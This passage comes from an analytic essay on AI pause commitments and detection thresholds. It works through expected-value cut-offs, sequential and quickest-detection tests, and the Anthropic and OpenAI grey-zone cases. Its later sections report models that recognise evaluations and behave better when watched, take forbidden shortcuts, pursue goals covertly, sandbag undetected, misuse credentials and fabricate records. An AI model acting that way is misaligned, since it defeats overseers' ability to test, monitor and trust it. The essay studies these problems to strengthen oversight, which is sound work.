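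Hardly anyone has written a detailed release condition. In Karnofsky's example it is a single clause, "until it can implement them". Stelling and colleagues scored companies on their policies for halting development until their controls are sufficient. No company scored above 50%, and eight scored 25% or less. xAI's policy was that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable".

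The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed agreed that a company without adequate safeguards should pause until its system no longer exceeds the capability threshold (0.83). This makes sense because the survey defined such thresholds by both capabilities and safeguards, so a company can get back under one by improving its safeguards. The experts agreed more strongly that a company should pause until it no longer exceeds a red line (1.27). But safeguards cannot make it acceptable to cross a red line, and models seldom become less capable, so that pause could end only if the company removed the capability, gave up the model or persuaded someone to change the red line.

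When a company hasn't written a release condition, it has to invent one during the pause. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI restored a limited way for models to run code, then reviewed its research workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. That is a reasonable way to handle an emergency, but it means the company sets the standard for resuming while the delay is costing it money.

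OpenAI's leaders have since proposed something closer to a general release condition. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggest common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, which could rise as confidence in alignment and security techniques grows. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. For the first limit, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that this gets harder as models become more capable.

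The proposal sensibly uses capability to decide where developers must stop and evidence about control to decide when they may continue. Its weak point is how it measures capability. OpenAI favours combining perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, and the proposal doesn't settle how it would be enforced.

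### A filled-in commitment

The commitment below is invented, for a company whose models are close to automating AI research. The numbers are placeholders.

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Capability | The model can do most of a week's work of one of the company's researchers without help. |
| Test | An outside evaluator sets 50 unpublished research tasks every three months and for each new version. Specialists try to get the model's best performance. |
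| Trigger | The model completes 30% of the tasks. The company thinks 60% would be dangerous, and the gap is the buffer. |
| Response | The company stops training more capable models and lets this one work only under monitoring, without internet access. Safety research continues. |
| Release condition | The company trains away all the misbehaviour it knows of. The evaluator then spends eight weeks looking for it in settings that the company has never used in training. Training resumes if none returns and the monitors catch 95% of the violations that the evaluator plants. |
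| If the company can't meet it | The pause continues, and the company publishes the results every three months. It may try again after changing its methods. |
| Who decides | The evaluator reports whether the trigger has fired and whether the company has met the release condition. The board's safety committee gives the order, and the chief executive can't overrule it. |
| Changes | The company reviews the terms once a year, but never during a pause. |

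If alignment is easy, the misbehaviour does not return, and the company loses a few months at most. If alignment is moderately hard, the misbehaviour returns in the evaluator's new settings, and the company keeps working on the problem instead of on a larger model. The commitment fails if alignment is so hard that the model recognises the evaluator's settings as tests and behaves well for all eight weeks. Planting violations shows whether the monitors notice known kinds of misbehaviour, but not whether they would notice a kind that nobody has thought to plant.

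## Setting the threshold when false alarms and missed warnings cost different amounts

Any trigger based on a test score needs a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off produces more false alarms, where the trigger fires although alignment is easy, but fewer missed warnings, where it doesn't fire although alignment is hard. The best cut-off depends on how bad each mistake would be and how well the test distinguishes easy alignment from hard alignment.

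### The probability at which a pause pays

In the running example, a pause is worth +20 in the hard world and -10 in the easy one. If the hard world has probability p, the pause has an expected value of 20p - 10(1 - p), which is positive when p is above 10/(10 + 20), or 1/3. The 10 is the loss from a false alarm, and the 20 is the loss from a missed warning, because a developer who carries on in the hard world gives up the gain from pausing. In general, the threshold is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the two losses. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) derives the same rule for deciding which donor kidneys should leave the normal allocation order, and writes it as 1/(1 + β), where β is the ratio of the two losses. Here β is the loss from a missed warning divided by the loss from a false alarm, which is 20/10, or 2.

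The developer starts with a 0.3 probability of being in the hard world, just below the threshold of 1/3, so it needs very little evidence to justify a pause. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence as how many times more probable an observation is in the hard world than in the easy one. Multiplying the current odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Moving from odds of 3:7 to 1:2 takes a likelihood ratio of (1/2)/(3/7) = 7/6, so an observation only 17% more common in hard worlds is enough. The developer gains little by acting on such a weak sign, since a pause at exactly the threshold has no net benefit on average.

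### Comparing three cut-offs

A test's sensitivity is the probability that it fires in the hard world, and its false-alarm rate is the probability that it fires in the easy one. The sign of misalignment in the last section had a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2. Suppose those rates come from the middle of three possible cut-offs on the same score.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Value if the pause is worth +20 in the hard world | Value if it is worth +200 |
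|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 2.65 | 29.65 |
| Middle | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 3.4 | 46.6 |
| Lax | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 53.5 |
| Pause whatever the test shows | 1 | 1 | 1 | -1 | 53 |

With the original payoffs, the middle cut-off is best. The strict one gives the most convincing alarms but misses half of the hard worlds. Lowering the cut-off from strict to middle adds results with a likelihood ratio of 2, so pausing for those is worthwhile. Lowering it again, from middle to lax, adds results that occur in 15% of hard worlds and 30% of easy ones. Their likelihood ratio is 0.5, so they are evidence that alignment is easy, and the developer shouldn't pause because of them. The lax cut-off's alarms still have a likelihood ratio of 1.9 overall, well above 7/6, but that figure is an average over strong and weak results. The developer should keep lowering the cut-off for as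 long as the results it adds have a likelihood ratio above 7/6.

A perfect test made agreement possible, but with an imperfect one, people who agree about the payoffs and the test can still disagree about where to set the cut-off. The optimist from the first section, who gives the hard world a probability of 0.1, needs a likelihood ratio of 4.5 to justify pausing. The middle cut-off is worth -0.2 to the optimist and the strict one +0.55. The pessimist, at 0.6, does best with the lax cut-off, which is worth +9.4. The strict cut-off is the only one of the three that both prefer to never pausing, but the pessimist would rather pause unconditionally (+8) than use it (+5.8).

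### When the stakes are catastrophic

Someone who shares Grace's view of the stakes might put the benefit of pausing in a hard world at +200, which lowers the threshold to about 5%. Pausing regardless of the test result is then worth 53. The lax cut-off is the best of the three, but it is worth only 0.5 more than that. The middle cut-off is worth 46.6, less than the unconditional pause, because the developer would carry on in a fifth of hard worlds. Once the benefit is above about 233, the unconditional pause is better than all three cut-offs.

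High stakes also increase the testing needed to show that a model is safe enough. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a regulator who judges releasing an unsafe model to be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and starts with even odds that the model is safe. If an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 100 and an acceptable one does so half as often, the regulator needs 915 prompts without a harmful answer. If the unsafe model's rate is 1 in 10,000 and the acceptable model's is still half that, the regulator needs 92,097. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts.

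Many people distrust arguments that depend on one huge number. Philosophers call this pattern fanaticism, because a large enough payoff can make a tiny probability outweigh everything else. If the hard-world benefit of pausing is +1,000,000, the developer should pause when the hard world has a probability above about 1 in 100,000, and no realistic test could bring the probability below that. This benefit is also the hardest number to measure, so the choice of estimate largely determines the answer. Someone who fears that a pause would hand the technology to a reckless rival can also change the answer by raising the easy-world loss from 10 to 100. If the hard-world benefit is +200, that moves the threshold from about 5% back to 1/3, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of the loss to the benefit.

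Still, the huge number may be correct, and choosing a smaller one because it is more comfortable is also a mistake. The forum post *When should the fire alarm go off* compares the losses from overestimating and underestimating the odds of a disaster by a factor of 20. With its parameters, underestimating can be much worse, especially when the disaster is very unlikely and very damaging.

People who disagree about the size of the hard-world benefit can often still agree on a cut-off. In the example, the middle cut-off is best for any benefit between about 12 and 47, and the lax one is best between 47 and 233, so two people who put the benefit at 60 and 200 should both choose the lax cut-off.

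Another approach limits the risk that remains after a silent test, without putting a price on a catastrophe. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026), which is about screening inputs to AI systems, looks at the share of dangerous cases among those the screen lets through and gives false alarms lower priority. In the running example, the probability of the hard world after a silent test is 18% with the strict cut-off, 10% with the middle one and 4% with the lax one, so only the lax cut-off would meet a limit of 5%. Choosing that limit still requires a judgement about how bad a missed warning would be.

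### Testing more than once

A developer that tests every new version, or every three months, gets many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose it runs the middle test five times, the results are independent, and a single alarm triggers the pause. In the easy world, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 - 0.8^5, or 0.67. Leaving aside the delay, this policy is worth 1.3, compared with 3.4 for testing once. The strict test does better when repeated, at 4.2, because five runs make up for its low sensitivity. A developer that tests more often needs a stricter cut-off or a better way to combine the results.

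It could wait for all five results and pause if at least three are alarms, which lowers the false-alarm rate to 6% and raises the sensitivity to 94%. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out in the 1940s how to reach a verdict sooner. In his sequential test, the tester updates the odds after every result and stops as soon as they are lopsided enough in either direction. Each alarm from the middle test multiplies the odds by 4 and each silence divides them by 4, so only the lead of one over the other matters. If the developer stops when alarms lead silences by two, or the reverse, it gets almost the same accuracy as with the five tests after 2.9 rounds on average. (Drug trials use stopping rules for similar reasons.)

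A bigger lead means fewer errors but more delay. The last three columns of the table below show the value of each rule when an extra round of testing reduces the pause's value of +20 by 0, 2 or 5.

| Lead required | Wrong verdicts | Average rounds | Waiting costs nothing | Each extra round costs 2 | Each extra round costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 5.9% | 2.9 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
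| 3 | 1.5% | 4.8 | 5.8 | 3.5 | 0.1 |

If time is short, the developer should act on the first alarm, even though one test in five gives the wrong answer.

Wald's method assumes that the tester follows the stopping rule, and a company under commercial pressure might not. Newer "anytime-valid" methods give a guarantee that holds whenever the testing stops. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains them as a bet. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets against the easy world in a game that is fair if the world really is easy. The chance of ever turning one dollar into twenty in a fair game is at most 5%, so an alarm that sounds at twenty dollars has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, however often anyone checks. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies this to audits in which the auditor picks each test after seeing the last result. The guarantee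 covers only false alarms, so a company that stops testing early can still miss a warning.

These calculations count each round as separate evidence, but Kaur warns that testers easily overcount. An expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each based on the last, has run one trial. If a benchmark consists of families of 25 similar prompts, and results within each family have a correlation of only 0.1, its effective size is about 29% of the number of prompts.

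### When the danger begins partway through

Wald's test helps a developer decide which of two worlds it is in, assuming the answer doesn't change during testing. But if Hubinger is right that most of what would make alignment hard hasn't happened yet, test results could look reassuring for years and then change. The developer would then need to notice the change as quickly as possible, a problem statisticians call quickest detection.

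The British statistician E. S. Page proposed a rule in 1954 that keeps a running total. For the middle test, the developer would add one point for each alarm and subtract one for each silence, never letting the total drop below zero, and would respond when the total reached a set level. Without the floor at zero, twenty silences could lower the total to −20, and the next twenty alarms would only bring it back to zero. In the early 1960s the Soviet mathematician Albert Shiryaev treated the same problem with probabilities. His method starts with a guess about how likely the change is in each period, updates the probability that it has already happened, and raises the alarm when that probability passes a threshold. This threshold depends on the cost of a false alarm and the cost of each period of delay, and it plays the same role as the 1/3 threshold for a single decision.

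*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) evaluates a detector by the average time to a false alarm if nothing changes and the average delay before an alarm if something does. Improving one worsens the other. Under a classical bound that *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) attributes to Gary Lorden, the shortest achievable delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, divided by the information in each test.

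If a developer runs the middle test every three months and accepts one false alarm every two and a half years, it can expect to notice a change after about 8 months. If it accepts only one every 25 years, the delay is about 17 months. Testing every six weeks would cut the 17-month delay to about 10 months, as long as the extra tests were equally informative. If the change doesn't affect the test results, perhaps because the model recognises the tests, testing will never detect it.

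Detectors built for AI show the same trade-off. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale of capability and uses simulated data to test how quickly the method would detect a doubling in the pace of progress. With moderate noise in the data, detection took two to three months. But in simulations with no acceleration, the method still gave a false alarm 38% of the time. So even if it caught every real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds that progress had accelerated by only about 2.6. On real data, the method estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95 from April 2024, just short of the factor of 2 that counts as a detection.

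*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests a monitor for models that start to misbehave broadly after narrow training. The monitor predicts when a measure of misbehaviour will cross 6%. It raised the alarm before the crossing in 4 training runs, at the same step in 16 and after it in 4. Its false-alarm rate was 2%, and all five false alarms came before the run's first crossing, so some may have been early warnings that the scoring counted as errors. A developer that counts every early alarm as false will end up with a trigger that gives no advance warning.

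### What a false alarm costs afterwards

The -10 in the example represents the direct harm from an unnecessary pause. A false alarm can also make the next pause harder, a concern known as "crying wolf".

Tornado warnings offer some of the best evidence for this effect. About 75% of those in the United States are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). This is the share of alarms that are false, not the false-alarm rate, and the comparable shares for the three cut-offs are 19%, 37% and 55%. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* finds that, across areas, a one-standard-deviation increase in this share raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%, with other factors held constant. The added casualties roughly offset the reduction from longer warnings. These percentages don't carry over to an AI pause, because only a few people have to act on it and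 they may see only one or two alarms. But with so few alarms, one prominent mistake could do more damage to trust. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) adds that openness by the agencies that issue warnings can help maintain trust.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped rewrite Anthropic's safety policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that if one company slowed down before it could show convincingly that the risk was high, others would probably see it as "crying wolf". He also says that when declaring that a model had crossed a line would have forced a damaging pause, he felt enormous pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but if such pressure did change the verdicts, the trigger would be less sensitive than intended, and a harsher response would make the problem worse.

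Rivals also gain from a false alarm. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader that pauses alone while a follower starts six months behind. Under the model's settings, the leader has about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. Even if the leader starts its pause at the best time, the modeled probability of a global catastrophe is 29%, compared with 6.7% if both sides pause for 24 months. A leader that uses several of its 12 months on a false alarm has less time left for a pause it needs.

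Suppose these after-effects double the loss from a false alarm to 20. The threshold rises to 1/2, and the strict cut-off is now best at 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the middle one and -1.3 for the lax one. If the hard-world benefit is 200, the lax cut-off is still best, at 50. Concern for credibility should therefore change the decision when the stakes are moderate, but it is a weak reason for waiting when they are catastrophic.

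A developer can also use more than one cut-off. Closer testing is far less burdensome than a pause, so its threshold can be much lower. The lax cut-off could trigger another round of tests, and the middle one could trigger the pause itself. The developer then keeps the sensitivity of the lax cut-off without risking its credibility on each alarm.

### Where the numbers come from

Few AI developers set thresholds this way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they mostly use capability as a stand-in for risk, without estimating how likely or severe the harm would be. Many also measure only the risk that a model adds to a baseline. If the baseline includes other companies' latest models, the total risk can keep rising while each new model appears to add little. Stelling and colleagues fault one company for naming the biology tests it uses without giving the score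 that would cause concern.

Measure 4.1 of the EU's Code of Practice, quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), commits signatories to clear, measurable thresholds for each systemic risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) usefully proposes that a clear threshold should lead several evaluators with the same resources to the same verdict on the same model.

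The most developed method for turning test scores into risk estimates is to ask experts in a structured way. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), cybersecurity experts looked at the hardest benchmark task that a hypothetical model could solve and estimated how likely a criminal group using that model would be to develop and deploy malware successfully. Repeating this with harder tasks gave a probability of harm for each level of performance. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) extends the method to whole risk models, which often contain tens of quantities, each estimated at five levels of capability. A company can use these probabilities to find which score corresponds to a 1% or a 10% risk, but it still has to decide which risk is too high.

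People disagree about how to weigh the costs of the two errors when setting a threshold. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues gave almost equal, moderate support to basing risk thresholds on expert opinion (0.63), the limits used in other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral (-0.02) about using the risks that people accept in daily life. They gave stronger support (0.90) to a principle from other safety-critical industries, under which a company facing a middling risk must add safeguards unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The "grossly" requirement favors false alarms over missed warnings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that different groups will tolerate different errors. A company bears most of the cost of delay from a false alarm, while the public bears much of the harm from a missed warning, so a company that sets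 its own cost ratio will tend to set the threshold too high.

The sensitivity and the false-alarm rate are harder to find than the cost ratio. Kaur recommends measuring sensitivity on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Laboratories routinely build such models, but they almost never report how often their tests detect them. The false-alarm rate is even harder to measure, because that requires a model known to be safe. For alignment, researchers can train a model to misbehave and see whether the test detects it, but a deliberate flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. A sensitivity of 0.8 measured this way is therefore best read as an upper limit. Experts could also estimate directly how often a given sign would appear in each world, much as the cybersecurity experts did for malware. Their answers would be rough, but with the original payoffs the developer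 only needs to know whether the likelihood ratio is above 7/6.

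## Acting when the evidence is ambiguous

The last section's calculations treat each test result as either an alarm or no alarm. In practice, a developer often can't convincingly argue that a model's risk is low or that it is high. Holden Karnofsky calls this range of evidence the "grey zone". The best-documented example is Anthropic's assessment of biological risk from its models.

### Biological risk at Anthropic

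Anthropic's original safety policy required stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, for models that could seriously help people with modest resources and expertise to make chemical or biological weapons. As long as its models failed quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could argue that the risk was low. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer make that argument. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high, because someone with good answers to biology questions may still fail in a laboratory.

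In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, although it hadn't determined whether the model needed them. Its policy applied the safeguards to any model that had reached the capability threshold or that the company had not yet shown to be far enough below it. Automatic filters screened the model's inputs and outputs for a narrow class of weapons-related content, and more than 100 security controls protected its weights. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust these protections if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

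More than nine months later, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky concludes that he was wrong to imagine a single "risk line". He had expected models to cross it early enough for companies to avoid imposing serious risks, yet late enough for a warning to have a realistic chance of prompting global action. He now expects a long gap between when companies can no longer make a good case that risk is low and when they can make one that it is high. That gap was one reason Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

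### A laboratory trial that settled little

Anthropic tried to resolve the uncertainty by supporting an extensive laboratory trial, which it didn't name, and it called the results ambiguous. The largest published trial of this kind, partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, came out in the same month. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks, without instruction, to complete tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous answers.

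Only 4 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group did better on most individual tasks. For example, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues designed an analysis that pooled the tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with either a modest hindrance or a large benefit.

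The trial was too small for such a difficult sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Suppose someone thought AI was equally likely to double a novice's odds or to make no difference. A trial like this would find no significant effect about 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if it made no difference (assuming the usual 5% rate of false positives). A null result would therefore lower their probability of a doubling only from 50% to about 40%.

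The trial also doesn't show whether the models have crossed a tripwire. Karnofsky's 2024 example of a tripwire was a 10% chance of success for a malicious novice. With 4 successes in 77 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. That range applies only to a simplified version of the work, with a fully equipped laboratory provided.

The trial made a very large effect from mid-2025 models look unlikely, and it suggests that written tests overstate how much a model helps a beginner. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But companies had released stronger models by the time the results came out, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as an estimate of the worst case. Anthropic's studies also took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

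### The rule-out standard

If proof of danger takes longer to collect than the next model takes to build, a developer that waits for proof may never act. The main answer is the rule-out standard, which requires safeguards unless the developer can rule the danger out.

The threshold formula from the last section shows when this makes sense. Suppose the safeguards bring a net loss of 1 if the model is harmless and a net gain of 20 if it is dangerous. They are worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is above 1/21, or about 5%. A developer that can't get its estimate of that probability below 5% should apply them even if it thinks the model is probably harmless.

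OpenAI has used the standard repeatedly. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT Agent, a system that can act on a user's behalf online, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. It had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is its threshold for High. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI staff member who believed that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI described the evidence in almost the same words when it launched GPT-5. In February 2026, it extended the approach to cyberattacks and treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it said it could not rule out that the model reached the threshold.

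On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the next level, Critical. The company restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored all its work as an agent and paused internal activities that didn't yet meet the stricter security requirements. It then looked for better evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of building attacks from known security flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. It also had experts test Astra on a hardened browser and operating system, where the model found previously unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

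OpenAI left the grey zone in under a month, while Anthropic was still in it after nine months. Testers can safely let a model attack real software in isolation and see whether the attack works. For biological weapons they have only substitute tests, and people can always dispute how well those predict the real thing.

### What the standard costs and whom it convinces

Precautionary safeguards burden everyone who uses the model, as well as the company that develops it. Anthropic's filters require a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes block legitimate questions. Karnofsky says they also took time from teams across the company, many of which had other priorities, and he is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, limited advanced security work to a small group of testers, and warned users that the safeguards might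 interrupt legitimate work, including work with no direct connection to cybersecurity.

These losses are bearable because the responses require fairly little sacrifice. But in the running example, a pause is worthwhile only when the probability of the hard world is above 1/3. A developer that paused whenever it couldn't get this probability below 5% would lose 8.5 on average by pausing at 5%. With those payoffs, the rule-out standard is good for filters and security but bad for pauses. It would be good for pauses only if the stakes were high enough to lower the threshold for pausing to about 5%.

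The standard also makes safeguards hard to remove. A developer that applied them because it couldn't rule out danger can drop them once it can rule danger out, but doing so gets harder with each new model. Anthropic's revised policy commits it to keeping at least its ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds.

"Cannot rule out" has persuaded outsiders less than proof would. *Risky Business*, from NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT Agent as High without definitive evidence. But Anthropic found that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for industry-wide action. A rival or a government that hears "cannot rule out" learns only that the probability of danger is above some small, unstated number. That may justify the company's own filters, but it gives a competitor little reason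 to slow down.

The wording confuses people too. In a discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, one commenter struggled to see the difference between a model that had reached ASL-3 and one that Anthropic was treating as if it had. Fortune (2026) reported that when GPT-5.3-Codex came out, Sam Altman wrote that it "hits" High for cybersecurity, while OpenAI's announcement said the company lacked definitive evidence of this. Outsiders also can't easily check that a company has put the safeguards in place. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of the ChatGPT Agent launch, calls such a security claim practically unfalsifiable from outside.

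### Models that recognise tests

Evidence about biological risk is ambiguous because the experiment that would settle the question is unethical. The problem is worse for alignment, because a misaligned model may recognise a test and behave well until it ends. Tests would then give the most reassuring results in some of the worlds where alignment is hardest.

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, trained models to avoid covertly pursuing goals of their own. Covert behaviour fell from around 13% of cases to 0.4%, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. But the models often noted in their reasoning that they were being tested, a recognition known as evaluation awareness. The researchers showed that this awareness reduced the misbehaviour, so part of the improvement may come from models behaving better when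 they recognise a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) warn in a follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, that greater awareness in future models could help them get around oversight.

Evaluation awareness has mostly risen in 2026. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

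It is less clear how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Anthropic saw only modest effects with Opus 4.8. *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz's review of the company's safety report, reports that when Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.6's internal representations of being in a test, the model became modestly more cooperative with harmful instructions. Anthropic adds that asking "is this a test?" may also be part of how the model spots people trying to misuse it, in which case it would ask in real use too. Mowshowitz says this shouldn't be hard to check.

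A larger effect appeared in November. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post based on a couple of days' work, reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at a single, rather artificial task. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made hardly any difference for the previous version (57% and 53%). These results are very tentative, according to peralice.

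The most careful comparison with real use found that models behaved worse in a test, the opposite of what people feared. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, the company's programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, even though they mentioned being tested in 57–84% of test cases and only 5–24% of real ones.

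The explanation seems to be what the models thought the test was for. When they correctly guessed that it tested whether they respected warnings, they respected them 61% of the time. When they guessed that it tested resistance to malicious instructions, which might make a warning look like a trick, they respected warnings only 23% of the time. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test cases match real ones only approximately. Still, if correct guesses raise scores this much, scores could improve as models get better at guessing a test's purpose, without any change in how they behave in real use.

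OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that the models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for ranking them. A trigger, however, depends on the level of a score, not just the ranking.

### When hard worlds hide their evidence

In the running example, this can more than halve the test's value. With the middle cut-off from the last section, the test fires in 80% of hard worlds and 20% of easy ones, which makes it worth 3.4. Suppose that in half of the hard worlds the model hides its misbehaviour, so the test fires there only as often as in easy worlds. The test's sensitivity is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and its value falls to 0.3 × 0.5 × 20 - 0.7 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.6.

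An alarm is still good evidence of a hard world. It is 2.5 times as common in hard worlds as in easy ones, and the developer needs a ratio of only 7/6 to justify a pause. Silence is much weaker evidence of an easy world than it would be if no model hid anything. After a silent test, the probability of the hard world is about 21%, but a developer that ignored the possibility of hiding would estimate it at 10%.

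Repeating the test doesn't solve this, because a silent result is exactly as likely when the model hides as it is in the easy world. After two silent tests the probability of the hard world is still 18.5%, and further silent tests can never bring it below 0.15/(0.15 + 0.7), or 17.6%. A developer that had promised to continue only if the probability was below 5% could never meet that condition with this test.

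How much hidden evidence matters depends on the stakes. With the original payoffs, the trigger is still better than never pausing unless evidence is hidden in more than about 94% of hard worlds. If pausing in the hard world is worth +200, hidden evidence cuts the trigger's value from 46.6 to 28.6, compared with 53 for pausing whatever the test shows.

Evaluation awareness could also cause false alarms, as in Hsu and Arnesen's comparison. If it doubled the false-alarm rate to 0.4 and left the sensitivity at 0.8, the trigger would be worth 2.0. The loss would be smaller than the loss from hiding, and a developer can discover the false alarms by checking what the model does in real use.

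### Adding evidence of a different kind

A second indicator that doesn't fail in the same worlds as the original test is a better remedy than more testing. Suppose a developer has one that fires in half of all hard worlds, whether or not the model hides its misbehaviour in tests, and in 10% of easy worlds. It is less sensitive than the original test was supposed to be. The table compares the options if the developer pauses after any alarm.

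| Evidence | Alarm in the hard world | Alarm in the easy world | Value | Probability of the hard world after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test, if no model hides | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 10% |
| Test, if half of hard worlds hide | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 21% |
| Same test run twice, half hide | 0.66 | 0.36 | 1.4 | 19% |
| Test plus the second indicator, half hide | 0.75 | 0.28 | 2.5 | 13% |

Running the same test again lowers the value slightly, because it adds false alarms and catches the hidden cases only by chance. The second indicator recovers about half of the loss.

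Truly independent indicators are hard to find. More realistic tests help for a while, but OpenAI warns that a setting one generation of models took for real may look artificial to the next. The company now combines fixed tests with observation of models in training and real use, and with AI agents that search aggressively for failures. According to Infobae, these searches have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. Observing models in real use helps because they seldom mention being tested there, but it would miss a model that waited for a rare opportunity.

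Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less dependable way to monitor it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor this way than its predecessor, and that it could underperform on tests without detection when researchers told it to. It also reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often. A developer would want both monitoring and compliance to improve, since weaker monitoring undermines some of the evidence for better compliance.

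Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company therefore intends to keep several parallel arguments for safety. The most useful would rest on evidence other than the model's behaviour, such as what its training rewarded or what researchers find when they inspect its internals.

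Outside reviewers can look at that kind of evidence if a company lets them in. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will place a team of six inside the company for four months to assess, among other things, whether training gave models any incentive to subvert their developers. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports but can't suppress a finding for being unfavourable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the four are good choices but objects that they will get less than the employee-level access Altman had pledged. Outside reviewers would also make a "cannot rule out" finding more persuasive, since a rival has less reason to suspect them of exaggerating or playing down a danger.

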